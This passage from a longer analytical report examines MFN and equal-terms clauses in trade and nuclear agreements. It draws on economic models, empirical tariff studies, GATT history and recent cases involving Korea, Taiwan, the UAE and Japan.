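In the war of attrition described earlier, the same payoffs led to years of delay because the first partner to sign could not withdraw. The outcome differs here because B can withdraw and is confident that the next round will succeed. If B expected C to refuse every time, B would settle for 2 and C would free-ride.

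Ludema's model also requires all three countries to take part in the negotiation, so that whichever country makes the offer can account for the temptation to free-ride. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, at least one country is always absent from the negotiation. The two models are therefore compatible, and Ludema's result supports negotiating jointly more than it eases concerns about negotiating in pairs.

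Ludema finds that if the three countries are alike, they gain equally under the rule. Without it, in some cases at most two of the three gain anything. He warns that switching to conditional MFN treatment could sacrifice much of what GATT members value.

Caplin and Krishna (1988) had been less favorable to the rule. In one of their models, four countries form a ring, and each trades with its two neighbors. Without the rule, every country bargains with both neighbors. With it, each country has only one tariff to bargain over, so it negotiates with one neighbor and extends the result to the other. The rule leaves tariffs higher and welfare lower. Horn and Mavroidis give a better explanation for this than free-riding. A country gives up more with each tariff cut because the cut also goes to its other neighbor, which is not part of that negotiation and gives nothing in return. The result depends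 on the assumption that the rule halves the number of negotiations.

In Caplin and Krishna's other model, A divides a fixed gain with either B or C. Without the rule, A plays B and C off against each other and keeps almost all of the gain. With the rule, C shares in whatever B obtains, so A's threat to turn to C puts much less pressure on B. Free-riding raises the payoffs of both weaker countries in this model, and the parties still agree immediately.

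### When the parties do not know each other's limits

In Ludema's model, A knows exactly how much it must offer. Phillip McCalman's 2002 paper on the rule considers the case of private information, in which governments do not know how much an agreement is worth to others.

Private information can cause delay again, even without free-riding. Suppose that in the example above C insists on either 4.5 or 5.5, with equal probability, and A does not know which. C is certain to accept 5.5, which leaves A with 15 − 4.5 − 5.5 = 5. An offer of 4.5 leaves A with 6 if C accepts. If a failed round is still worth 4.5 to A, this lower offer gives A 5.25 on average. A therefore offers 4.5, and the first round fails half the time.

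Reciprocity may help here too. According to Bagwell and Staiger, combining it with the MFN rule gives governments a reason to reveal their true preferences. Reciprocity fixes the rate at which countries exchange concessions, so a government that pretends to be reluctant cannot improve that rate and can only end up with less trade than it wanted. Large differences between countries weaken this effect.

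### When a leading country prefers to negotiate in sequence

A hub that can choose between joint and sequential talks compares what it must pay under each. *Negotiating Free Trade* (Aghion, Antràs and Helpman, 2004) studies a leading country that can offer free trade to both followers at once or sign with one and then invite the other. A refusal ends the talks. Members of a free trade area drop tariffs only among themselves, unlike countries cutting tariffs under the MFN rule.

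In joint talks, each follower must get at least what it would have with no agreement. In sequential talks, only the first follower must get at least that much. The second must get at least what it would have if it stayed outside the first agreement, which may be more or less than it would have with no agreement. The leader therefore prefers sequential talks if being left out of the first deal would hurt at least one follower, and joint talks if it would benefit both. In sequential talks, the leader negotiates last with the follower that would lose most, or gain least, from being left out.

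The trade pattern often determines which case applies. In one of their examples, the leader exports a good to both followers. A deal with one follower raises demand for the good and therefore its price, so the other follower must pay more. In another example, the leader imports a good from both followers. A deal with one again raises the price, but the other follower gains because it sells the good.

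In the following invented cases, each country gets 6 with no agreement. The leader keeps whatever remains after paying the followers.

| Total for all three under free trade | Total for the leader and its first partner alone | Country left out | Leader's payoff from joint talks | Leader's best payoff from sequential talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 4 | 18 | 20, with everyone |
| 30 | 16 | 8 | 18 | 16, with everyone |
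| 20 | 17 | 4 | 8 | 11, with one partner only |
| 17 | 12 | 4 | 6, no agreement | 7, with everyone |

In the top two rows, free trade gives the three governments a larger combined payoff than any other arrangement. Aghion and colleagues prove that the leader then always brings both other countries into the agreement. Its choice of joint or sequential talks affects how the parties divide the gains, but not whether they reach free trade.

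This changes if governments put enough weight on the profits of protected industries. In the third row, the governments jointly do best with an agreement between two of them. The leader stops there, although joint talks would have led to free trade. In the fourth row, joint talks fail because the leader would have to give each follower 6 out of 17, leaving only 5 for itself. Sequential talks succeed because the country left out of the first agreement would fall to 4, so it will accept 4 to join. But the three governments' total falls from 18 to 17, so they are collectively worse off by their own standards.

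Sequential talks cause less trouble in this model than in Bagwell and Staiger's because the leader is assumed to guarantee the first follower's payoff whether or not the other follower joins, which rules out opportunism. Transfers also matter, because without them the leader would get the same from free trade whether it negotiated with the followers in sequence or together, and would strictly prefer sequential talks only if it intended to leave a follower out.

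### Why talks may cluster

Robert Pahre argued in 2001 that MFN clauses push states to hold their negotiations at the same time, or "cluster" them. A simple example shows one reason why. Suppose a tariff cut would harm A by 5 and benefit B and C by 4 each. Under the MFN rule, A cannot give the cut to one without the other, so if A made a separate deal with B, C would get the cut without giving anything in return. B would give at most 4, so A would lose at least 1. But if A negotiates with both at once and makes the cut depend on both giving something in return, it can ask each for 3 and gain 1.

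Aghion and colleagues' logic also favors joint talks under the MFN rule. The rule extends early concessions to countries that have not yet signed, which improves their outside options, and a leader prefers joint talks when that happens. A clause that covers only earlier signers should favor joint talks less strongly, since it gives later partners nothing in advance. It still gives the hub a reason to find out, before signing the first agreement, what it will have to concede in the last.

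Reciprocity weakens the case for clustering. If it prevents each deal from affecting outsiders, countries could in principle negotiate only in separate pairs. Bagwell and Staiger offer several reasons why countries hold joint rounds anyway. One is that they need to write common codes of behavior. Also, Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that talks in pairs favor the stronger country in each pair, which wastes joint gains if countries cannot compensate each other with payments. Joint talks avoid this loss even if no pair's deal affects outsiders.

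Joint rounds also let countries balance concessions across the whole group. In the 1930s, American negotiators often split a tariff cut, giving part of it to one partner and the rest to another so that each deal balanced separately. In a joint round, A can give its entire cut to B and ask C for a concession in return for the benefit C gets from that cut.

When trade patterns are more complicated, some deals are possible only if several countries negotiate together. If A wants access to B's market, B to C's and C to A's, no pair has anything to exchange, but all three can gain from one joint bargain. Each government then has to see what it gains indirectly from deals between others, which is much easier if all the talks happen together.

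The table lists what has to hold for these predictions to apply to other two-party agreements.

| Prediction | Observability | Transfers | Absent parties | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later deal takes value from an earlier partner | The hub and the later partner know the earlier terms | Most severe if the equal-terms rule does not cover side payments | The earlier partner is absent from the later talks | The earlier partner cannot adjust its own terms or claim compensation |
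| The hub concedes little in early deals | The later partner can see the first deal | The hub can compensate its first partner | The later partner is absent from the first talks | The first deal stays in force if later talks fail |
| Compensation protects an absent partner | The partner can detect and measure its loss | Side payments do not prevent it from responding | It is large enough for its response to hurt | It may withdraw concessions of its own |
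| Free-riding does not block a full agreement | Parties know one another's payoffs | Parties can divide the gains through the terms or by payment | Everyone affected is at the table | A signer can withdraw if others refuse |
| A leader's choice of joint or sequential talks changes the division of gains, not the final membership | The last partner can see the first deal | Parties can pay one another freely | The first deal affects those outside it | Later deals cannot reduce the first partner's payoff |
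| Negotiations cluster in time | Parties can follow one another's talks | Not required if concessions can balance across the group | Outsiders would receive early concessions for nothing | Early deals remain tentative until the others are complete |

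## Did countries free-ride or delay in trade negotiations?

A country that free-rides on a tariff negotiation does not take part in it, so it leaves little evidence. Ludema and Mayda (2009), in *Do countries free ride on MFN?*, had no public record of who negotiated over which product in the rounds they studied, so they looked for an effect on tariffs. If free-riding matters, a country should charge lower tariffs on goods it imports from a few large suppliers than on goods it imports from many small ones.

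### Why large suppliers negotiate and small ones do not

Suppose country A will cut its tariff on cloth if the countries that export cloth give it something in return. An exporter that supplies 40% of A's imports gets 40% of the exporters' benefit from any cut. If it stays out, the remaining negotiators also settle on a much smaller cut, because they count only their own benefits. An exporter with 10% of the market gets a quarter as much from a given cut, and its absence shrinks the cut by roughly a quarter as much, so it loses only about a sixteenth as much by staying out. In Ludema and Mayda's model, the most an exporter will give up to take part is roughly proportional to the square of its market share.

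Their measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of these squares. It is 1 for a single supplier, 0.68 for two suppliers with 80% and 20%, 0.5 for two with half each, and 0.1 for ten of equal size. When the index is high enough, the exporters together pay A enough to adopt the tariff that is best for everyone. When it is low, the smaller exporters drop out and free-ride, and the tariff stays higher.

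Under GATT's principal-supplier practice, countries request a tariff cut on a product only if they are its main suppliers, individually or as a group. Ludema and Mayda show that this is close to the best available answer to free-riding. One exporter with 40% of the market would negotiate the same tariff with A as four with 10% each, since either way the negotiators receive 40% of the exporters' benefit. But the squared market shares add up to 0.16 for the single exporter and only 0.04 for the four, so the single exporter will give up about four times as much to get that tariff. Starting with the largest suppliers therefore produces the lowest tariff that countries will agree to voluntarily.

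The practice limits the damage from free-riding, but small exporters still free-ride, and they gain more for their size than the exporters that made concessions in exchange for the tariff cut.

Negotiators have also defined products very narrowly to try to stop outsiders from benefiting. In 1904 Germany and Switzerland agreed on a lower tariff for certain mountain cattle, which had to be reared at least 300 meters above sea level and graze above 800 meters for at least a month each year. A standard classification of goods now limits this tactic, and the United States imports most products from more than one country.

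### The effect on US tariffs

Ludema and Mayda compared US tariffs in 1995–99, when the Uruguay Round cuts took effect, with supplier concentration in 1993, the final year of the main negotiations. They accounted for domestic political pressure and for the share of imports from Canada and Israel, which had free trade agreements with the United States.

| Industries compared | Number | Change in the tariff when the index rises by 0.1 |
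|---|---|---|
| Broad industries | 75 | −0.78 percentage points |
| Broad industries, using Canada's supplier concentration to predict that of the US | 75 | −0.68 percentage points |
| Narrower industries | 386 | −0.37 percentage points |

The first estimate is almost a fifth of the average tariff, which was 4.2%. American lobbying might affect both tariffs and the number of foreign suppliers. The second estimate addresses this problem, since American politics is unlikely to affect who sells to Canada. It is similar in size to the first but statistically less certain. The third is half as large as the first, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

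Ludema and Mayda also calculate that all exporters would take part once the index passed about 0.42. If every industry reached that level, US tariffs would be a third lower on average. This is their estimate of how free-riding affects US tariffs, and it depends on their model as well as the data.

They found the same pattern in US tariffs for 1983, after the Tokyo Round of 1973–79. Supplier concentration explained about 8% of the variation between products and their political variables explained 2%, leaving about 90% unexplained.

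A few large exporters might simply be better at lobbying. To check this, Ludema and Mayda looked at quotas, anti-dumping duties and other nontariff barriers. Governments often aim these at individual countries despite the MFN rule, so lobbying should affect them but free-riding should not. The researchers found no significant link between these barriers and supplier concentration, which supports the free-riding explanation. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the barriers could still fall as concentration rises.

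The tariff results also suggest that two proposed remedies for free-riding did not fully work. Supplier concentration would not have affected tariffs if reciprocity had kept outsiders from gaining anything, or if fear of a breakdown had made every country take part, as in Ludema's 1991 model.

Direct evidence on reciprocity is mixed. Michael Finger and his co-authors found in 2002 that none of the Uruguay Round delegations they surveyed had tried to calculate the concessions it received. Baybars Karacaovali and Nuno Limão found in 2008 that the European Union made deeper tariff cuts on products whose main suppliers had cut tariffs more on EU exports. Both studies compared the size of tariff cuts, whereas Bagwell and Staiger define reciprocity in terms of changes in trade volumes.

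### Evidence from other countries

Ludema and Mayda (2013), in *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?*, extended the test to more than 30 WTO members. Free-riding should matter most where the importer has market power, meaning it buys enough of a product to push down the price foreign suppliers receive. Such a country gains by keeping its tariff high, and its suppliers gain most from a cut. As predicted, tariffs were higher where importers had more market power, and this effect was weaker where suppliers were more concentrated. Ludema and Mayda estimate that WTO negotiations lowered the average tariff by 22% to 27% compared with what these countries would have chosen without cooperating.

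In a 2011 draft of the article, Ludema and Mayda estimate the reduction at 17% to 20%. They also estimate that countries had achieved between 63% and 80% of the possible reduction, and that free-riding prevented the rest. Developing countries had achieved a larger share of their possible reduction than developed countries, because they buy from fewer suppliers. Their average index was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for developed countries.

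Differences between products follow the same logic. Instruments had an index of 0.7 and some of the largest predicted cuts. Footwear had an index of 0.4 and some of the smallest, although domestic political pressure probably also contributed.

All these percentages depend on an estimate of the tariffs countries would set without negotiating. Ludema and Mayda obtained it by setting the index to zero, a value no real market reaches. The results are therefore good evidence that free-riding made tariff cuts smaller but did not prevent them, and weaker evidence of how much smaller they were.

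### What would have happened without the MFN rule?

Governments could end this kind of free-riding by abandoning the rule and cutting tariffs only for countries that make concessions in return. *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2021) simulates this for the Uruguay Round. The paper estimates a model of many connected two-country negotiations from 1990 trade flows and the tariffs agreed in the round, then lets countries charge different tariffs to different partners.

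Without the MFN rule, the result would have been worse than free-riding. The world would have lost all the real income it gained from the round's tariff bargaining and ended up slightly poorer than in 1990. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Party Tariff Negotiations* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2018), attributes this to "inefficient over-liberalization", meaning that countries would have cut their tariffs too far.

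A tariff cut can be too large, as an invented example shows. A buys 100 units of cloth from B and 100 from C. It then lowers its tariff for B alone and moves 10 units of its orders from C to B, where each unit costs 0.5 more to produce, which wastes 5. C has lost orders, so it lowers its price by 0.1 on the remaining 90 units, which saves A 9. A and B together gain 4 and C loses 9, so the three lose 5 overall. If every pair of countries does this to others, they can all end up poorer.

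Segal's distinction between too little agreement and too much applies here. Ludema and Mayda measured the loss from cutting tariffs too little under the MFN rule, and the simulation suggests that cutting them too much without the rule would have caused a larger loss. Ludema and Mayda think it would be premature to drop the rule on the basis of their findings.

The simulation does not test whether the rule causes delay, because each pair of countries bargains as if the results of all other negotiations were fixed, so no country can gain by waiting to see what others sign. The simulation also compares two extremes. A clause that covers only earlier signers, or one that requires later beneficiaries to match the original concession, might perform differently from either.

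### Small cuts in the early GATT rounds

The best-known evidence for foot-dragging is the slow progress after GATT's first round in 1947. *Gradualism in the GATT* gives these figures:

| Rounds | Method | Tariff reduction | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annecy, Torquay, Geneva and Dillon, 1949–61 | Product by product | 14% over all four | Fewer than 10,000 in each, and 4,400 in the Dillon Round |
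| Kennedy, 1963–67 | Across-the-board formula | 38% | 33,000 |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | Across-the-board formula | 33% | – |

It attributes the small cuts to countries delaying from one round to the next. John Evans, a former member of the US delegation, said that a country's tariff "has value as bargaining counter in future rounds". A formula makes this delay harder because every country cuts most of its tariffs at once.

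In the simplest version of the model, the hub delays its tariff cut until its last agreement. The model produces gradual cuts only with an added feature, such as a limit on side payments, a time lag between agreements or a high risk that talks will break down. Countries also negotiated product by product in the 1947 round and still made large cuts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they held back cuts for later rounds. They should have had the most to gain from holding back then, unless they did not expect many more rounds.

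There are several other explanations for the small cuts:

- Congress limited what American negotiators could offer. It allowed tariff reductions of about 15% in 1955 and 20% in 1958, then 50% in 1962, just before the Kennedy Round.
- Many European countries still had import quotas and currency controls for much of the 1950s, so a lower tariff did not always let in more goods.
- The Annecy and Torquay rounds were largely about admitting new members.
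- Free-riding under the MFN rule would also have made product-by-product cuts smaller.

The change of method is not a clean test either, because many countries departed from the formula or ignored it in the Kennedy and Tokyo rounds, and bargained over the exceptions one product at a time. The United States returned to the product-by-product method in the Uruguay Round, yet its average tariff fell by about 1.75 percentage points between 1993 and 1999, a large reduction for a country whose tariffs then averaged around 4%.

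*Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2020) examines records of the Torquay Round of 1950–51 that the WTO has declassified, including the offers and counteroffers that governments made on individual products. The records suggest "a lack of strategic behavior among the participating governments". If countries had bargained hard for position, the offers and counteroffers should show it.

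Bagwell and colleagues attribute this to the MFN rule and to multilateral reciprocity, the balancing of concessions across the whole group. A country has less to gain from tactics in any single negotiation if it knows that it will receive other countries' tariff cuts and can rebalance its own offers.

This counts against the foot-dragging explanation, because Torquay was one of the rounds with small cuts. But the two accounts could both be true. Countries could easily revise their deals within a GATT round, so they had little to gain from foot-dragging there, but changing deals between rounds took a formal renegotiation. A government could therefore bargain straightforwardly at Torquay while holding back some products for the next round, and a record of offers would reveal little about those products. Governments may have dragged their feet between rounds, but the small cuts alone don't show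 that they did.

### The treaties that followed 1860

In January 1860, Britain and France signed a commercial treaty that became the center of a network of treaties. Britain abolished most of its remaining duties on manufactured goods from every country. France replaced its bans on many British goods with duties of at most 30%, but reserved the lower rates for countries that signed treaties with it. By the end of 1866, it had agreements with Belgium, the German customs union, Italy, Switzerland and Austria, among others. These treaties contained most-favored-nation (MFN) clauses.

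France was in effect a hub, and countries that had not signed with it paid higher duties and risked losing sales to those that had. The models predict that countries will sign quickly in these conditions, and most of France's neighbors signed within seven years. Britain gave up this source of pressure by offering its tariff cuts to everyone, so countries could keep their own tariffs high and still sell freely in Britain. It had decided that free trade was in its own interest anyway.

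Economic historians disagree about whether the treaties had much effect on trade. Olivier Accominotti and Marc Flandreau argued in 2008 that they did not. They held that the main liberalization came earlier, when countries lowered tariffs on their own in the 1850s, and they found that the treaties did not generally increase trade between pairs of countries.

Markus Lampe studied the question again in 2009 with data on individual products, and found that the treaties increased trade in some of them. Both results can be right, because the treaties cut duties on only some goods. They could help the exporters of those goods without changing a country's total trade much.

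The network is therefore better evidence that exclusion can speed up signatures than that the treaties achieved much. Even the evidence on speed is limited, because France also had diplomatic reasons to sign and nobody knows how quickly its neighbors would have signed without MFN clauses.

### Conditional MFN in the United States

The United States tried to prevent free-riding by making MFN treatment conditional. John Jay, then responsible for foreign affairs, explained the policy to Congress in 1787, writing that if France had bought a privilege "at a great price", the Dutch should not be able to demand it "without any price at all". According to Ludema and Mayda, the United States did not fully accept unconditional MFN treatment in its trade treaties until 1923.

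The United States had very few tariff agreements under this policy, which should have helped it sign many if free-riding had been the main obstacle to lower tariffs. Around 1900, American negotiators signed a series of treaties to lower tariffs on both sides, but the Senate never approved most of them. Domestic support for protection was probably a bigger obstacle than free-riding by foreign countries.

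The condition also meant that whenever the United States made a concession to one country, others had to negotiate over what would count as an equivalent concession in return. In 1919 the US Tariff Commission reported that treating each case separately led to misunderstandings and friction with countries that were supposed to be on an equal footing.

By then, the United States was also a major exporter of manufactured goods and wanted equal treatment in foreign markets. It could hardly demand equal treatment unconditionally while refusing to grant it. The policy therefore changed because of new American interests as well as the defects of conditional treatment, so the change does not show that a matching requirement can never work. Such a requirement would be easier to apply if the original agreement defined what counts as a match, which the American treaties left to later negotiation.

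### Delay and opportunism

Of the predictions, free-riding under the MFN rule has the best support in the trade record, since it appears across many products and countries. There is much less evidence on delay. The studies of tariffs and supplier concentration compare the outcomes of completed rounds and do not measure how long countries waited or whether waiting got them better terms.

WTO members began the Doha Round in 2001 and never completed it. *Dragons, Giants, Elephants and Mice* finds that exporters became more concentrated on average between 1993 and 2012, which suggests that a completed round would have lowered tariffs. Supplier concentration may help predict how far countries will cut tariffs if they reach an agreement, but it is a poor guide to whether or when they will reach one.

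Opportunism against earlier signers is also difficult to observe, because the MFN rule and reciprocity exist partly to prevent it. The simulation of the Uruguay Round suggests that discriminatory deals would have been costly, but this is a prediction about a world without the MFN rule. The French treaties are the closest example in this record of a clause that covers only earlier signers, but no comparable group of countries signed similar treaties without one.

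## What have equal-terms clauses done in chip and nuclear agreements?

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each signed an agreement with the United States before a neighbor did, and each got a written promise of equal terms. In the 1970s, Japan instead put off ratifying a nuclear treaty while it sought inspection terms as good as Western Europe's.

### South Korea's clause on chip tariffs

In November 2025, the United States was planning tariffs on chips but had not set them. South Korea had agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States, which in return cut its general tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%. Because the chip tariff was still unknown, Korea accepted a clause that tied its chip tariff to other countries' terms instead of fixing a rate.

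The clause covers chip tariffs under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. According to the White House fact sheet, the United States "intends to provide" terms no less favorable than those it may offer in a future agreement covering at least as much chip trade as Korea's, "as determined by the United States". The commitments on other goods are firmer. The United States "will reduce" its tariff on Korean cars to 15%, and it intends to charge no more than 15% on medicines. The chip clause specifies no tariff rate, and the United States decides whether it has given Korea equal treatment.

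An earlier announcement had promised Korea treatment no worse than "any other country", according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. (The institute is a registered agent of a Korean state research body.) The size limit appeared only in the final wording.

### What Taiwan obtained two months later

Taiwan, which trades more chips with the United States than Korea does, reached its own deal on 15 January 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* lists at least $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is complete, the duty-free limit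 falls to 1.5 times the plant's capacity.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Taiwan trades U.S. investment for tariff relief, setting precedent for Korea’s chipmakers* (2026) gives the example of a plant that can make 1 million wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Its owner could import 2.5 million wafers duty-free during construction and 1.5 million a year afterwards. If the first allowance is also annual, the plant's output makes up for the reduction, so the company can supply American customers with 2.5 million duty-free wafers a year during and after construction. A company that wants to avoid the tariff entirely must therefore eventually make in the United States two-fifths of the wafers it sells there.

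Taiwan signed after Korea and got a formula, while Korea had got only a comparison. Waiting may have helped, but Taiwan also made a large investment commitment tied to chips. Until then, its goods faced a general tariff of 20%, according to Focus Taiwan, while Korea had already secured 15%. The $250 billion commitment may contain less new money than it appears to, because US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it includes $100 billion that the chipmaker TSMC had already committed.

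### Would Korea have to match Taiwan's investment?

A US official quickly played down the idea that Taiwan's deal would set the standard. "Separate agreements for separate countries", the official told reporters on 16 January, according to The Korea Herald. The same day, Lutnick said that memory chip makers could either produce in the United States or pay a 100% tariff.

The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *U.S. semiconductor tariff bill comes into focus, forcing Seoul to prepare* (2026) warned that if Korea used the clause to ask for Taiwan's terms, Washington could ask for investment on Taiwan's scale. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, Korea's two main chipmakers, had announced investments of about $41 billion in the United States.

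The wording allows two interpretations. "Terms" could mean only the tariff, in which case Korea would get the same relief for the $350 billion it had already pledged. It could also mean both the tariff relief and the investment required to get it. Korea would then have a right to the same formula, which bases relief on 2.5 times American capacity and so gives none where that capacity is zero.

John Quinn, a litigator who has handled tariff disputes, makes a similar point in The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026). Samsung and SK hynix make no memory chips in the United States, so he finds it unclear how Korea would qualify for Taiwan's exemptions. The $37 billion plant Samsung is finishing in Texas is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The clause leaves open whether a foundry's capacity would count toward an allowance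 for memory.

Even if Korea matched Taiwan, it would probably pay more for the same terms. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*, TSMC benefits from being close to its American customers, whereas memory makers keep costs down by concentrating production in very large clusters. Memory makers would lose some of that advantage by moving part of a cluster abroad.

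Korea's equal-terms clause discourages Washington from favoring Taiwan, and Taiwan has a similar promise. According to To Vima's *US and Taiwan seal trade deal centered on chips and investment*, Washington promised not to treat Taiwan worse than other trading partners if it raises chip tariffs. If the United States exempted Korean chips without requiring new plants, Taiwan could request the same exemption, and Washington would lose much of its leverage to secure Taiwan's investment.

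### Korea's clause up to December 2026

The United States has not yet imposed the broad chip tariff that both partners prepared for. A 25% tariff took effect in January 2026, but it covers only certain advanced AI chips that companies import and then re-export. It excludes memory chips, Korea's main concern.

Korea's clause has not yet had a tariff to apply to. In May, the United States lowered tariffs on Taiwanese car parts, wood products and aircraft components but left chips out (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. formalizes tariff concessions for Taiwan under investment MOU*, 2026). Taiwan was still negotiating quotas for individual companies and wanted them settled before any tariff began (NTD, *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*, 2026). A review that could lead to wider tariffs was due on 1 July, but the US government had still not published it in late August (Stan,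 *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). In late November, Taiwan's cabinet again noted that Washington had announced no broader chip rate, according to a Taiwanese news report (聯合新聞網, *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*).

Korea has used the clause as a starting point for talks. In September, Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan cited it and said both governments would proceed "in the spirit of the joint fact sheet", according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026). But in October, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Washington wanted more chip investment from Korea, separate from the $200 billion investment package already under discussion, and would probably apply Taiwan's formula to Korea. If so, the hub is asking an early signer to invest more for terms it thought it already had. The JoongAng report relies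 on unnamed Korean officials, who have an interest in presenting new demands as going beyond the agreement.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) increased the pressure on 25 November. It proposed tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, using Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) sets out the rates for partners that already have an agreement:

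| Partner | Proposed tariff | If the USTR finds talks and commitments unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 15% | Up to 25% |
| Taiwan | Up to 15% | Up to 25% |
| Japan | Up to 15% | Up to 20% |
| Switzerland | Up to 15% | Up to 20% |
| European Union | 15% | Up to 20% |

None of these tariffs is in effect, and the USTR will hold a hearing on 25 January 2027. Its complaint about Korea focuses on chips, including state support for a new cluster in the country's southwest. Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, or about $299 billion, to build plants there, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026).

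Korea's clause does not protect it from this threat. The clause covers Section 232 tariffs on chips, while the proposal uses a different law and exempts chip products that are subject to Section 232. Washington can therefore pressure Korea's chip industry by threatening tariffs on its other exports, without offering better chip terms to anyone. As in the MP3.com case, whether the clause applies depends on the form of the later measure.

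The threat had not changed Korean policy by the end of November. Officials expected the 15% rate to hold and planned no major changes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*. Kim called keeping the cap "a solid result in itself", since Korea's trade surplus with the United States had reached $102.3 billion in ten months, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The Korea Times' *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (2026) reports that the chipmakers were preparing to sign nonbinding agreements on land and infrastructure for the new cluster.

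So far, the general 15% rate has been more useful to Korea than the promise of comparable treatment. The Supreme Court struck down the original country-specific tariffs in February, and Washington replaced them with others under different laws. Even so, the November proposal would add at most 2.5 percentage points to an existing 12.5% tariff, for a total of no more than 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). Crowell & Moring is less certain, because the official notices don't specify whether the figure is a limit on the combined tariff. Washington can also withdraw a definite commitment. Quinn recalls that Korea negotiated an exemption from US steel tariffs in 2018, and Washington revoked it in 2025 with 30 days' notice.

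Washington may yet give Korea equal terms when it sets a chip tariff, so it is too early to call the clause a failure. There is no good evidence that the clause made Korea sign sooner. Korea had a strong reason to sign with or without a promise about chips, because it wanted to escape a 25% general tariff.

### The United Arab Emirates and uranium enrichment

The United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009. American law requires such an agreement before companies can make significant exports of nuclear material or reactors. The country promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Both processes can serve a civilian power program but can also produce material for nuclear weapons.

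In an agreed minute attached to the agreement, the United States promised the Emirates terms "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The comparison covers only agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation. If another state gets better terms, the minute provides for two steps:

1. At the Emirates' request, the United States supplies full details of the better terms, as far as its laws and its agreement with the other state permit.
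2. If the Emirates then asks, the two governments discuss whether to amend their agreement to restore equality.

The first step gives the Emirates the disclosure that an early signer needs. The second is much weaker, because it entitles the Emirates to discuss better terms but not to receive them. An amendment would also have to go before Congress.

Saudi Arabia resisted a similar ban for years, and its 2026 agreement with the United States leaves it a path to enrichment. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review such an agreement. If the agreement meets the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, it takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution against it, which the president can veto. The act does not require a partner to give up enrichment altogether, so the Saudi terms alone do not mean that Congress must vote to approve the agreement.

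A Saudi right to enrich, even one subject to further conditions, would be a clear case of better terms under the minute. The Emirates could then ask for the details and for talks, but it might not want to enrich. It renounced enrichment in a 2008 policy paper, before it signed the agreement, and banned it by law in 2009. It buys fuel abroad for its four reactors, and a fleet of that size would hardly justify the cost of an enrichment plant. If the Emirates chose not to use the clause, that would not prove the clause worthless, since the government might prefer its existing arrangement or use its claim to obtain something else.

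The clause had already proved too narrow in 2015, when the United States and other powers accepted limited Iranian enrichment in an agreement with Iran. That agreement did not trigger the minute because it was not an American nuclear cooperation agreement, but the Emirates had reason to see it as better treatment for a rival. Ed Royce, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the Emirates no longer felt bound by their renunciation of enrichment. They did not formally change their position.

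The regional limit also let the United States accept looser terms elsewhere. Its 2014 agreement with Vietnam has no binding ban on enrichment, only a political statement that Vietnam intends to rely on the international market for fuel. Under a worldwide clause, the Emirates could have asked for the same terms.

The clause may have restrained the United States within the Middle East. Talks with Jordan stalled over enrichment, and no Saudi agreement followed for many years. This fits the prediction that a hub will hesitate to improve its offer if earlier signers can ask for the same. But American officials and members of Congress already opposed the spread of enrichment, so they would have had reason to resist Saudi demands even without a promise to the Emirates. The eventual agreement with Saudi Arabia shows only that the clause was too weak to stop Washington once it had decided to give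 way.

The value of signing early is easier to see. A South Korean consortium won the contract to build the Emirates' reactors in December 2009, the same month the agreement took effect, and all four were running by 2024. Saudi Arabia kept the option of enrichment but did not build a comparable fleet during that time. Signing early therefore benefited the Emirates even if a later signer got better legal terms, though money and domestic planning also help explain the difference.

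### Japan waits for Europe's inspection terms

Japan had no equal-terms clause when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970. It sought parity before ratifying the treaty in June 1976. Until then it was not bound as a party, so signing let it express support while keeping most of its bargaining power.

The treaty has many parties, but the inspection rules come from separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA inspections under one of these agreements, which it can conclude alone or together with other states.

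Euratom, the European nuclear authority, already inspected civilian plants in its member states. Japan was concerned that the IAEA might mostly verify Euratom's work but inspect Japanese plants more directly. Japan's nuclear industry would then face more disruption and a greater risk of exposing commercial secrets than its West German competitors. When Japan signed the treaty, its government said that its inspection terms must not put it at a disadvantage compared with other parties.

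Euratom and its non-nuclear-weapon members signed their agreement with the IAEA in 1973, so Japan could see the terms it wanted to match. Japan reached a provisional agreement with the agency in early 1975, under which the IAEA would use Japan's national inspection system on terms comparable to its arrangement with Euratom. Japan had to maintain a system good enough for the agency to rely on, so it matched Europe's obligations as well as receiving similar benefits.

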